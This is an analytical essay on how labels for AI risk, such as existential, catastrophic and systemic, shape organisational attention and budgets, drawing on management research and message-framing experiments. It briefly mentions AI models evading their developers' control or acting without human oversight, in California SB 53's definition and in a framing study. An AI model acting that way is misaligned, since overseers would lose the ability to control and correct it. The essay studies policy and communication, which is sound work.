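# How the risk framing of advanced AI affects organisational priorities and resource allocation

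## The labels and the resources they are said to move

Risk framing means describing a danger in a way that stresses some of its features, such as its scale, timing or victims, over others. If an AI system can find and exploit flaws in software, a bank may treat it as a fraud problem, a defence ministry as a weapon for hostile states, and a foundation worried about human extinction as an early sign of systems that escape their developers' control. These descriptions can all be true, but responding to each requires different specialists, tests and budget lines.

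Governments, foundations, AI companies and research groups mostly use five labels for the dangers of advanced AI: existential risk, catastrophic risk, systemic risk, security and present harm. Some critics make the distraction claim, which is that attention to extinction reduces the attention or resources given to people whom AI systems already hurt. Anyone testing this claim has to be careful about what the labels mean, and even more careful about what would count as evidence that a label changed a budget.

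### What the labels mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought *existential risk* into academic use in 2002, for outcomes that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord later defined it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that both definitions cover more than extinction. A collapse without recovery or a lasting dystopia would qualify even if billions of people survived. In December 2022, the US Congress defined existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The U.S. Code uses a separate term, *global catastrophic risk*, for events that would significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale. A permanent worldwide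 tyranny would therefore count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but not under the one that applies to the US Department of Homeland Security.

*Catastrophic risk* has no agreed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation, the harm must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that wrongly refused loans to a million people over ten years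 would not meet the definition, whatever the total loss. Since "catastrophic" can describe harm to just over 50 people or to all eight billion, two organisations that both work on "catastrophic" risk may have very little in common.

*Systemic risk* is the European Union's term, and it classifies dangers mainly by their source. *Article 3*, the European Commission's reproduction of the EU AI Act's definitions, ties the term to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. Discrimination by a very capable model could count because it affects fundamental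 rights, and a biological attack could count too.

Officials use *security* more loosely, for dangers in which an adversary, such as a hostile state or a criminal group, attacks a target with an AI system or steals the system itself. *Present harms* are the damage that AI systems already do: discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and loss of work.

People can apply a label in ways that differ from its written definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) borrow a distinction from philosophy between a manifest concept, which people think they are using, and an operative concept, which actually governs how they sort cases. They argue that many AI safety researchers would agree that their field exists to reduce harms from AI systems, yet often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to it. The operative concept matters more for a study of budgets, because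 grant officers use it to decide whether an application falls within a programme.

### Severity and timing

People often place these labels on a single scale from present harm to existential risk, which conflates how bad a harm would be with how soon it would come. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), a paper on research priorities in AI ethics, identifies four separate dimensions behind the words "near-term" and "long-term": how advanced the AI systems are, how far off the impacts are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and a research question can rank high on one and low on another.

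A harm from AI can be both near-term and catastrophic. If an AI system broke into a group of hospital networks next month with no person supervising it, and more than 50 patients died, the harm would meet California's threshold for catastrophe. The system would not have to be more intelligent than its makers. Legal definitions allow for such a case because they mostly don't specify when a harm must occur. The EU AI Act, for example, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, deliberately separated timing from severity. It set a five-year horizon and asked for severity on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), so a panellist could rate a risk as both close and catastrophic. Several panellists noted that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing,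 not a judgment of how important the risk was, which is a reason not to read any such ranking as a pure measure of priorities.

The labels "near term" and "long term" add to the confusion. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that "near term" is a poor name for bias and inequality, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and that "long term" is a poor name for failures to control AI systems, which may cause significant harm within a decade if they have not done so already. The labels can also make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, and they flatter those who describe themselves as "long term".

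A cause can also precede its worst effect by years. Ord calls a state of affairs an existential risk *factor* if it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or weakens the ability to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself; a war between great powers is the usual example. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that documented effects of existing AI, on the balance of power between states, companies and citizens and on the reliability of information, may already be factors of this kind. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) similarly argues that surveillance, automation and military uses of AI are likely to become more disruptive as capabilities grow, and that today's problems affect how vulnerable a society will be later. Both arguments concern plausible pathways, and neither includes a measure of how much risk those pathways add. Even so, an organisation cannot sort its work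 by date alone, because the same project on surveillance could count as work on present harms or on future risks.

### History: the extinction statement of May 2023

The dispute over labels predates the sentence that made it famous. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, the social study of science, and research on algorithmic bias and fairness. AI safety has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control and later attracted people whose main aim was to reduce existential risk. According to Bristow and colleagues, the two communities often had little substantive contact.

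In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Three days later the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models, published a reply on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute. DAIR (2023) called it dangerous to be distracted by an imagined utopia or apocalypse, and listed what the letter had left out: exploited workers, mass data theft, a surge in synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. In mid-May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to public warnings by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton by similarly urging attention to present problems.

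On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Goudarzi (2023), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the other signatories at more than 350. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, which people found difficult, and to show worried experts how many others shared their concern. It was therefore an attempt to use a label to shift attention. It did not rank extinction above present harms, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the negative impacts already felt across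 the world.

In one reply published the same day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once. Since they had not, most signatories presumably thought the danger was some way off and depended on an unpredictable scientific advance. In that case, they concluded, the harms already under way should come first, and extreme risks should be part of the conversation without dominating it.

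The argument is about timing, but Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the statement on grounds of severity. His rule is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could end the species. One objection is that the rule would forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a large enough disaster. Price grants that this is fair in general, but replies that leading scientists in the field think the probability of disaster from AI is far from tiny.

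Neither argument determines how much money each risk should get. Price's rule is for identifying which dangers deserve consideration, and a danger can deserve consideration without deserving half the money. He accepts that finite funds force choices, and recommends handling short-term and long-term risks together. The reply by Lazar and colleagues does not account for the need to act before a harm occurs. If safeguards take ten years to build, a danger ten years away is urgent now. Their premise that runaway AI was some way off was a judgment about the systems of 2023, so readers have to check it against later ones.

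VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, cited the view of an expert working group she belonged to that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warranted urgent attention. International AI meetings in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety, but policymakers at the 2025 Paris summit moved away from existential risk. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomed this shift for the time being because resources were increasingly limited.

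### Attention, resources and choices

Claims about the effect of a label often mix up three outcomes. *Attention* means what an organisation's leaders discuss, monitor and write about. *Resources* are money, staff and computing power (the processors and processor time researchers need to train and test models). *Choices* are decisions with a definite result, such as a legislature passing a bill, a foundation turning down an application or a company delaying a model.

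Evidence about one of these outcomes is not evidence about the others. Lazar and colleagues were describing attention when they observed that 10 Downing Street had invoked extinction risk and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. A government can mention a risk in a strategy document without committing resources to it, so the mention does not show how many people the government then hired. The critics whom Bristow and colleagues describe allege a diversion of both funding and intellectual effort, while some on the other side dispute that the imbalance in resources exists at all. Counting headlines cannot settle that dispute, because it is about the amount of resources each side receives.

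### What would show that the label did it

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million in one year to work on extreme risks from AI, and $20 million the next year, after a widely reported warning about extinction. The warning may not explain the increase, because in the same months companies released more capable models, several AI systems caused serious incidents, and the foundation's total spending on AI rose from $40 million to $80 million. Extreme risks received a quarter of that total in both years, so their priority, measured as a share of spending, did not change.

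The effect of the warning is the difference between the $20 million and what the same foundation would have given in the same year without it. Nobody can observe that second figure, so an analyst has to estimate it. One way is to find a similar foundation that saw the same models and the same incidents but paid little heed to the warning. If its spending on extreme risks went from $10 million to $18 million, the estimated effect is the first foundation's rise minus the second's:

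(20 − 10) − (18 − 10) = $2 million.

This estimate assumes that the two foundations' funding would otherwise have changed in the same way. But a foundation that listens to warnings about extinction was probably already inclined to fund work on that risk, which would inflate the estimate. A widely publicised warning may also have influenced the second foundation a little, which would lower it.

Even a sound estimate of how much money a warning raised would not measure the effect of its label, because the same experts, with the same evidence, might have raised as much by speaking of "large-scale accidents". To isolate the label's effect, a researcher has to hold the evidence fixed and vary only the description, for instance by giving grant officers identical proposals under randomly assigned headings. Such an experiment is less realistic, since a choice on a questionnaire commits no funds.

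Causes are at least as hard to separate in the actual record of 2023 as in the example. Lazar and colleagues described AI capabilities leaping and extinction risk entering mainstream debate in the same year. The official mentions they listed came before the May statement, so the statement cannot have caused them. It is similarly hard to separate the causes of California's law. In the findings that open the text in AGORA, the legislature cites advances in model capabilities as a reason to act, along with a report commissioned by the governor and testimony at hearings. Those advances might have led to some law whatever terms people used, but the category of catastrophic risk could still have shaped what the law covers. A label's influence on the content of a decision is easy to miss if one asks only whether the decision would have happened.

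The label may also have come after the decision. Suppose the foundation's board had approved the $20 million in March, the warning appeared in May, and the annual report in December explained the increase by the danger of extinction. The label would then have justified a decision that it did not cause. A researcher can tell the two cases apart only from the internal record, meaning the date of the vote, the earlier drafts, the options the board turned down and the reasons it gave at the time. Public explanations are weak evidence because an organisation has an incentive to choose the most persuasive description of what it already wants to do. Lazar and colleagues suspected something similar of the industry leaders who signed the statement, arguing that the leaders' proposals for regulation would further strengthen their own power. Those leaders could have wanted power and also sincerely feared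 the danger, so evidence of the first motive does not show which of the two produced the proposals.

A label used only to justify one budget may still influence the next. Once the foundation has committed in its annual report to reducing existential risk, staff have to defend each of the next year's grants in those terms, and an application to study bias in hiring software becomes harder to approve.

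## How a threat label changes budgets and routines inside an organisation

A foundation's grant officers can approve only the applications they have time to read, and its board can vote only on the proposals it receives. Management researchers have studied limits like these since the 1940s, mainly in companies. Their work describes how the description of a danger could change a budget. Managers notice an issue, categorise it, hear colleagues argue for it, and then decide what to spend. Field studies support some of these steps, while others rest on theoretical essays. The companies in the main field studies sold newspapers, books and mobile phone services, so applying the results to AI requires a further inference.

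### Limited attention

In 1947 the political scientist Herbert Simon argued that people cannot consider every consequence of a decision or every alternative to it, and that organisations influence decisions by steering what their administrators notice. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) developed this idea into a general account of how companies behave, in which a company's actions depend on how it distributes its decision-makers' attention. Ocasio defines attention as noticing, encoding, interpreting, and focusing time and effort on both *issues*, such as problems, opportunities and threats, and *answers*, such as proposals, projects and procedures. Because attention includes time and effort, it is partly a resource, and the time an analyst spends on one risk is not available for another.

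Ocasio's account has three principles. People act on the few issues and answers they are focusing on. What they focus on depends on their situation. The organisation largely creates those situations through its rules, resources and relationships, which shape who attends which meeting and what is on the agenda.

Ocasio's evidence for the second principle comes from littering experiments that the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators ran in public parks and parking garages. People littered less in a clean place than in a dirty one, and even less in a clean place where they saw an actor working for the researchers drop some litter. Ocasio argues that seeing the actor litter drew their attention to the rule against littering, which they then followed.

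The third principle draws on Joseph Bower's 1970 study of investment decisions in a large American company. Proposals passed through several stages, and managers at each stage defined the situation differently and paid attention to different issues. Something similar could happen to a proposal about AI. An engineer might report that a model gives unreliable answers, a division head might pass this on as a legal risk, and the finance committee might see only a request to hire two more lawyers.

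*Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph and colleagues, 2024) describes Ocasio's theory as influential in strategy research, but it is still a theory. The littering experiments show that a small change in a situation can change which rule people have in mind, as a new label on a familiar danger would have to do, but they don't show that money follows attention.

### Threats, opportunities and the staff who promote them

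Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson proposed in 1987 that when an executive hears a development described as a "threat", the word brings to mind a mental category whose meaning influences the response. In their account, a threat is a negative situation in which loss is likely and the organisation has little control, while an opportunity is a positive one in which gain is likely and the organisation has a fair amount of control. If a law firm learns that a chatbot can draft contracts, its partners may interpret the same facts as a threat to their fees or as an opportunity to serve clients more cheaply.

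*Strategic Issues* (Teixeira, Serra and Miller, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how organisations interpret such developments and finds that threat and opportunity are the most widely used categories. But it classes Dutton and Jackson's paper as a theoretical essay. *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*, by Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner, takes up one of Dutton and Jackson's predictions because it still lacked empirical support: that the label affects how much top executives take part in a decision.

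An organisation's characteristics can also influence which label it uses. In a 1990 study summarised by Teixeira and colleagues, Thomas and McDaniel found that chief executives' labels were related to their organisation's strategy and to how its top team processed information. If cautious organisations both call more things threats and spend more on protection, the label and the spending will be correlated even if the label has no effect.

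An organisation may label something a threat and still not act on it. Dutton and Duncan (1987), in *The creation of momentum for change through the process of strategic issue diagnosis*, proposed that once an issue has caught decision-makers' attention, momentum for change depends on how urgent they judge it to be and how feasible they think it is to do something about it. In a 1988 empirical study, which Teixeira and colleagues also summarise, Dutton and Webster found signs that people are drawn to issues that look solvable. An organisation could therefore neglect a danger that its managers believe is grave because none of them can think of a useful first step.

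Executives do not find most issues themselves. Dutton and Susan Ashford argued in 1993 that middle managers are central to getting issues onto an organisation's agenda, and called this activity *issue selling*. The seller has to choose how to frame the issue, which arguments to present, and whether to bundle it with something the executives already care about. Suppose a manager wants $300,000 to test a hiring model for bias. She can present the same work as a matter of fairness, as protection against lawsuits, or as practice for testing more dangerous models later.

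Dutton and Ashford's paper is also a theoretical essay, but it suggests that word counts from budget documents can mislead. If a board has recently funded several proposals about catastrophic risk, staff will learn to use the phrase, and its frequency could rise sharply while the projects stay much the same.

### Why threats can make organisations rigid

*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argued that individuals, groups and organisations react similarly when they perceive a threat to their vital interests. They take in less information through fewer channels, and control becomes concentrated in fewer people, higher in the hierarchy. Both changes push the organisation towards the response it already knows best. A software company that fears a data breach might cancel its outside consultations, require the chief executive to approve every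 release, and run its usual security checks twice.

If a threat resembles earlier ones, a practised response under central control may be faster and safer than improvisation. But according to *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a later review, such rigidity is often harmful when a threat is large, unforeseen and new. Many people would describe advanced AI that way.

Staw and colleagues based their case on existing research, including experiments on stress in individuals, and collected no new data on organisations. Companies may not behave like stressed individuals. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action* argues that established companies are often rational, active and innovative when their technology is threatened, contrary to the usual view that they cling to a doomed technology.

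Another difficulty comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. Suppose a manager must choose between a certain loss of $1 million and an even chance of losing either $2 million or nothing. The average loss is $1 million in both cases, but people facing such choices tend to gamble. If managers behave the same way, the prospect of a loss should make them take more risks, whereas Staw and colleagues would expect them to fall back on habit.

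Four decades of further research have not settled which threats produce rigid responses. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on threat rigidity in *Old Habits Die Hard* and found that researchers had often used this popular theory loosely and done little to develop it. They list the question of which threats produce rigidity as future work.

### Gilbert's study of newspapers and the internet

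The two predictions can both be true if an organisation is bold with its money but rigid in how it works. Clark Gilbert (2005) reached this conclusion in *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, a qualitative, case-by-case comparison of how eight newspapers, owned by four companies, responded to the internet. The internet was what management researchers call a discontinuous change, one that upsets existing assumptions about how a business creates value and earns money from it.

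Gilbert distinguished two kinds of inertia. *Resource rigidity* is an organisation's failure to change where it invests, and *routine rigidity* is its failure to change the processes that use those investments. A newspaper that spends nothing on a website shows resource rigidity. If it spends millions on one but fills it with yesterday's printed articles, it has overcome resource rigidity but not routine rigidity.

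He coded what managers said and wrote for signs of threat, which Dutton and Jackson had defined as something negative, likely to bring a loss, and hard to control. This put perceptions on a single scale from threat to opportunity.

Seeing the internet as a threat helped newspapers release money for online businesses. An established newspaper depends on its existing readers and advertisers, so its managers have good reason to fund what those customers already want, and a small online business with uncertain returns looks worse than a profitable printed paper. This changes once managers expect to lose the printed paper's revenue. Gilbert concluded that a perception of threat was both necessary and sufficient to overcome this resource rigidity, and that seeing the internet only as an opportunity did not bring a serious commitment.

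The same perception made the newspapers' routines more rigid, much as Staw and colleagues had described. Authority moved up to senior managers, and people experimented less and concentrated on existing resources. Executives were spending heavily to defend the newspaper, so they tended to build an online version of it. They did less to test new ways of gathering content or selling advertising, even though they now had the money.

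Where a company put its online business into a separate unit, the people running it could see the internet as an opportunity and experiment. They didn't need to feel threatened to get funding, because the parent company felt threatened and was already providing it. *Change in the presence of residual fit* (Gilbert, 2006), a longitudinal case study of one newspaper organisation, found that perceptions of threat and opportunity could coexist in separate units. However, senior managers then had to deal with the inconsistencies between a unit that was defending the old business and one that was building its replacement.

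In the newspaper study, Gilbert observed perceptions of threat but did not randomly assign some newspapers to hear the word "threat", so the study cannot isolate the effect of the label. Managers can perceive a threat because somebody has described it well or because advertisers have started to leave. The internet was also growing throughout the period, and investors were putting large sums into online companies, which could have raised both the alarm and the spending. The study supports a link from perceived threat to investment and routines, but the link from the word to the perception still depends mostly on Dutton and Jackson's argument.

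### The replication in bookselling and telecommunications

In *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021) repeated Gilbert's study in two other industries, using data that followed companies over time. The cases came from German book retailing and European mobile telecommunications, according to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest from ESCP Business School. König and colleagues found important anomalies when they tested Gilbert's theory in the new setting, and then used the cases to revise it.

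Their main change was to split the scale from threat to opportunity into two. One dimension is whether managers expect a loss or a gain, and the other is how much control they think they have. Dutton and Jackson's definitions had tied the two together, so that a threat meant loss with little control and an opportunity meant gain with a fair amount of it. But a bookseller can expect to lose sales to online shops and also believe that a good website would win some of them back. Once König and colleagues had separated the dimensions, the pattern for investment looked like this:

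| What managers expected | Perceived control | Investment in the change |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent loss | Low | Stayed rigid, which could harden routines as well |
| Imminent loss | Medium | Loosened |
| Imminent loss | High | Stayed rigid |
| Gain, on an issue they thought especially relevant | High | Could loosen |

The result for medium control is intuitive. Managers have little reason to spend if they think nothing they do will help, and may see no need to if they think the problem is already under control. Expected loss is most likely to change a budget when managers think the outcome is bad and their own spending could alter it.

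These findings contradict Gilbert's conclusion that perceiving a threat is both necessary and sufficient to loosen investment. Expected loss was not enough when control was low or high, and an expected gain could also loosen investment. In Gilbert's newspapers, routines became more rigid while funds were being committed, whereas König and colleagues found that expected loss and low control could make routines more rigid by keeping investment fixed. An organisation in that position gets no new funds and does not change its methods.

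The replication supported Gilbert's claim about separate units and added an explanation. A unit set up to carry out the change developed its own identity, and its members came to see gains and feel in control. FORRT's replication atlas, a public record of repeated studies, lists the overall outcome as "mixed".

König and colleagues say that their revision resolves long-standing contradictions between research on threat rigidity and research based on prospect theory. They may be right, but they derived the revised theory from the same cases that exposed the anomalies, so its fit with those cases does not test it independently. An earlier study, *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, also separated the dimensions associated with the two theories. In that study, threats had the effects that the literature predicted, but opportunities did not. This is some reason to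 trust the results about loss more than the result about gain, although the earlier study measured organisations' actions in general, not their resource rigidity.

ESCP advises managers to use discourse to shape how colleagues see a change, while also managing the sense of control. This advice goes further than the cases, which show only that perceptions and investment moved together in a few companies. An executive who deliberately tries to create a perception may not succeed.

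### What this implies for an extinction label

None of these researchers studied warnings about human extinction. What follows is an inference from their findings.

An agency that inspects the security of a country's electricity grid might learn that a new AI model is very good at finding software flaws. One official might write a memo describing the model as an early step towards systems that could cause human extinction. Another might describe it as a tool that criminals could use within a year to break into grid control systems, and recommend isolating those systems from the internet.

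The extinction memo describes an enormous loss, but the agency has no power over how companies train their models and no tested remedy to buy, so its perceived control is low. The loss also may not seem imminent, and König and colleagues' result concerns imminent loss. Their findings would predict that the agency leaves its budget roughly unchanged. It might add extinction to its list of risks, ask for more approvals from senior staff, and continue its existing inspections.

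The intrusion memo describes a much smaller loss, but one that would fall within the agency's own responsibilities and has a partial remedy. The agency would therefore be expected to move money towards the problem. Gilbert's results suggest that much of this money would pay for more of the agency's usual inspections, even if the new attacks called for a different kind of test. If the remedy were so complete that managers felt fully in control, they might regard the problem as solved and stop considering the expected loss when setting the budget.

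This prediction conflicts with the reasoning that many people use to defend the extinction label. In Huw Price's argument about severity, a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves attention even if it is improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme would reduce the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a million. It would save 8,000 lives on average:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

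Suppose that a second programme, at the same cost, would reduce the chance of an accident that kills 50 people from 60% to 10%. It would save 25:

50 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 25.

Someone who compares the averages would fund the first programme. The management research suggests that many managers would fund the second, because a reduction of one in a million feels like no control, however large the number it multiplies. They might also have a good reason, since nobody can measure a reduction that small with any confidence. Either way, a credible account of what their money could achieve might persuade them where a more frightening description would not.

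Whether the word "extinction" implies low control, however, depends on who hears it. A company that trains the most capable models can delay one, but an electricity inspector can't. A research group founded to prevent extinction may regard new funding for the subject as a gain and feel able to use it well, which brings the group closer to the last row of the table. A warning can also suggest a remedy indirectly. The May 2023 statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, dangers for which governments already have agencies, treaties and budgets, and some officials may have concluded that they could do something about AI too.

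A larger uncertainty is whether findings about commercial threats apply to societal ones. The newspapers stood to lose their own revenue, whereas extinction would harm everyone, so the loss doesn't appear in any single organisation's accounts and each may leave the expense of preventing it to others. A ministry may worry more immediately about looking negligent if it ignores a warning signed by famous scientists.

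In *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) offer a theory of this second kind of threat, the threat of losing legitimacy. They argue that decision-makers who find their environment ambiguous will separate symbolic actions from substantive ones, so that they can change one while protecting the other. A ministry might respond to an extinction warning with a speech and a paragraph in its national strategy but leave its spending unchanged. That would be consistent with the official mentions of extinction risk in 2023.

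If the inference is right, organisations that could already do something about the danger should have shifted their existing budgets most in response to extinction warnings. It would be evidence against the inference if an agency responded to such a warning by shifting a large part of its existing budget, with no remedy in mind and no new outside funding.

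## What risk messages change: concern, support and decisions

Gilbert's newspaper study did not establish whether the wording of a warning changes how people see a danger. Several teams have now tested this for the extinction label by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of AI's dangers, or none. Most recruited members of the public and asked how worried they were, which is easy to measure but only distantly related to how organisations set budgets. Fewer asked about support for policies, and fewer still counted signatures or donations. A large experiment on state legislators measured their attention to emails about AI, but it compared messages about competition and ethics and did not test an extinction warning.

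### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all three experiments.

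Hoes and Gilardi compared four groups. One read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks. A second read five about its immediate risks, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that these ratings might mix two judgments, so in May they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The June experiment used all three questions.

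The table below shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so even if no headline had any effect, three or four results would probably have fallen below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The adjusted p-values allow for this.

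| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
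| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. All but one of the other rows also show a rise, though most of those rises are too small to distinguish from zero. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those rows should show falls.

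The exception matters more than the article's title suggests. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual threshold for significance. Perhaps a biased hiring tool looks less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the larger June experiment found no such fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as the one in May is hard to reconcile with that interval, but a very small fall is possible. Differences between the experiments could also matter. Half of the May sample was British, and each person in it rated one statement about each kind of risk, whereas the June participants rated all of the statements.

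Even after reading about extinction, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's press statement on the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

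The control group read nothing, so some of the measured effect may come from reading about AI at all, whatever the subject of the headlines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, has a better comparison. It randomly assigned participants one of four readings, and the baseline was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

Hoes and Gilardi do not report a later survey of the same people, so their article does not show whether the effects lasted even a week. The distraction claim is usually about years of coverage, which is very different from reading five headlines in one sitting. An experiment of this kind could completely miss a slow shift in attention.

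### The audience at a Harvard event

A book talk exposes people to much more risk messaging than five headlines do. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

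The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Afterwards, 29 gave a higher probability, 6 gave a lower one, and 54 did not change their answer. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was an increase of only one of the broad bands in which people could answer.

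The Harvard respondents were not typical. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 when asked a similar question that did not assume unimpeded development. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the Harvard respondents already agreed with the May 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. That left little room for agreement to rise, and the event raised it to 96%, but the share who agreed strongly grew from 73% to 85%.

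Kestin and Soares also had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel some pressure to report one, even anonymously. A pilot study by Noah Wilson provides even weaker evidence because it relied on people's own reports of how they had changed. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks.

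Among the 15 people at the Harvard event who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the 10 self-described experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts resist such arguments, but across the whole audience, the more someone already knew, the less the event raised their estimate. This matters for resource allocation because many of the people who set budgets for AI research will have heard the arguments before.

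### Support for policy

Concern need not turn into support for any particular policy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's account of her Oxford master's dissertation, describes an experiment that measured both concern and policy support. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe if somebody misused it or it escaped control. One version described only the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

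The frightening article raised perceptions of existential risk the most. In the group that read it, 9% chose the highest point on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

The order was different for regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and average support was highest for the hopeful article. A summary posted beneath Johanna's account says that hope creates greater support for regulation, but she reports that the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. The extra fear therefore brought no detectable extra support, but the data don't establish that hope works better than fear.

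Johanna's explanation for the hopeful article's results fits König and colleagues' finding about perceived control. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective, and they found the article more credible. But she did not randomly assign those beliefs, so people who already favoured regulation may have been more likely to call it effective. She used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could have produced the results. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants funded the study, and she had not published the full dissertation when she wrote her account.

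Focus groups suggest that some people support specific rules without accepting the extinction argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions as they listened to a script. Participants in the July round supported six proposals, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

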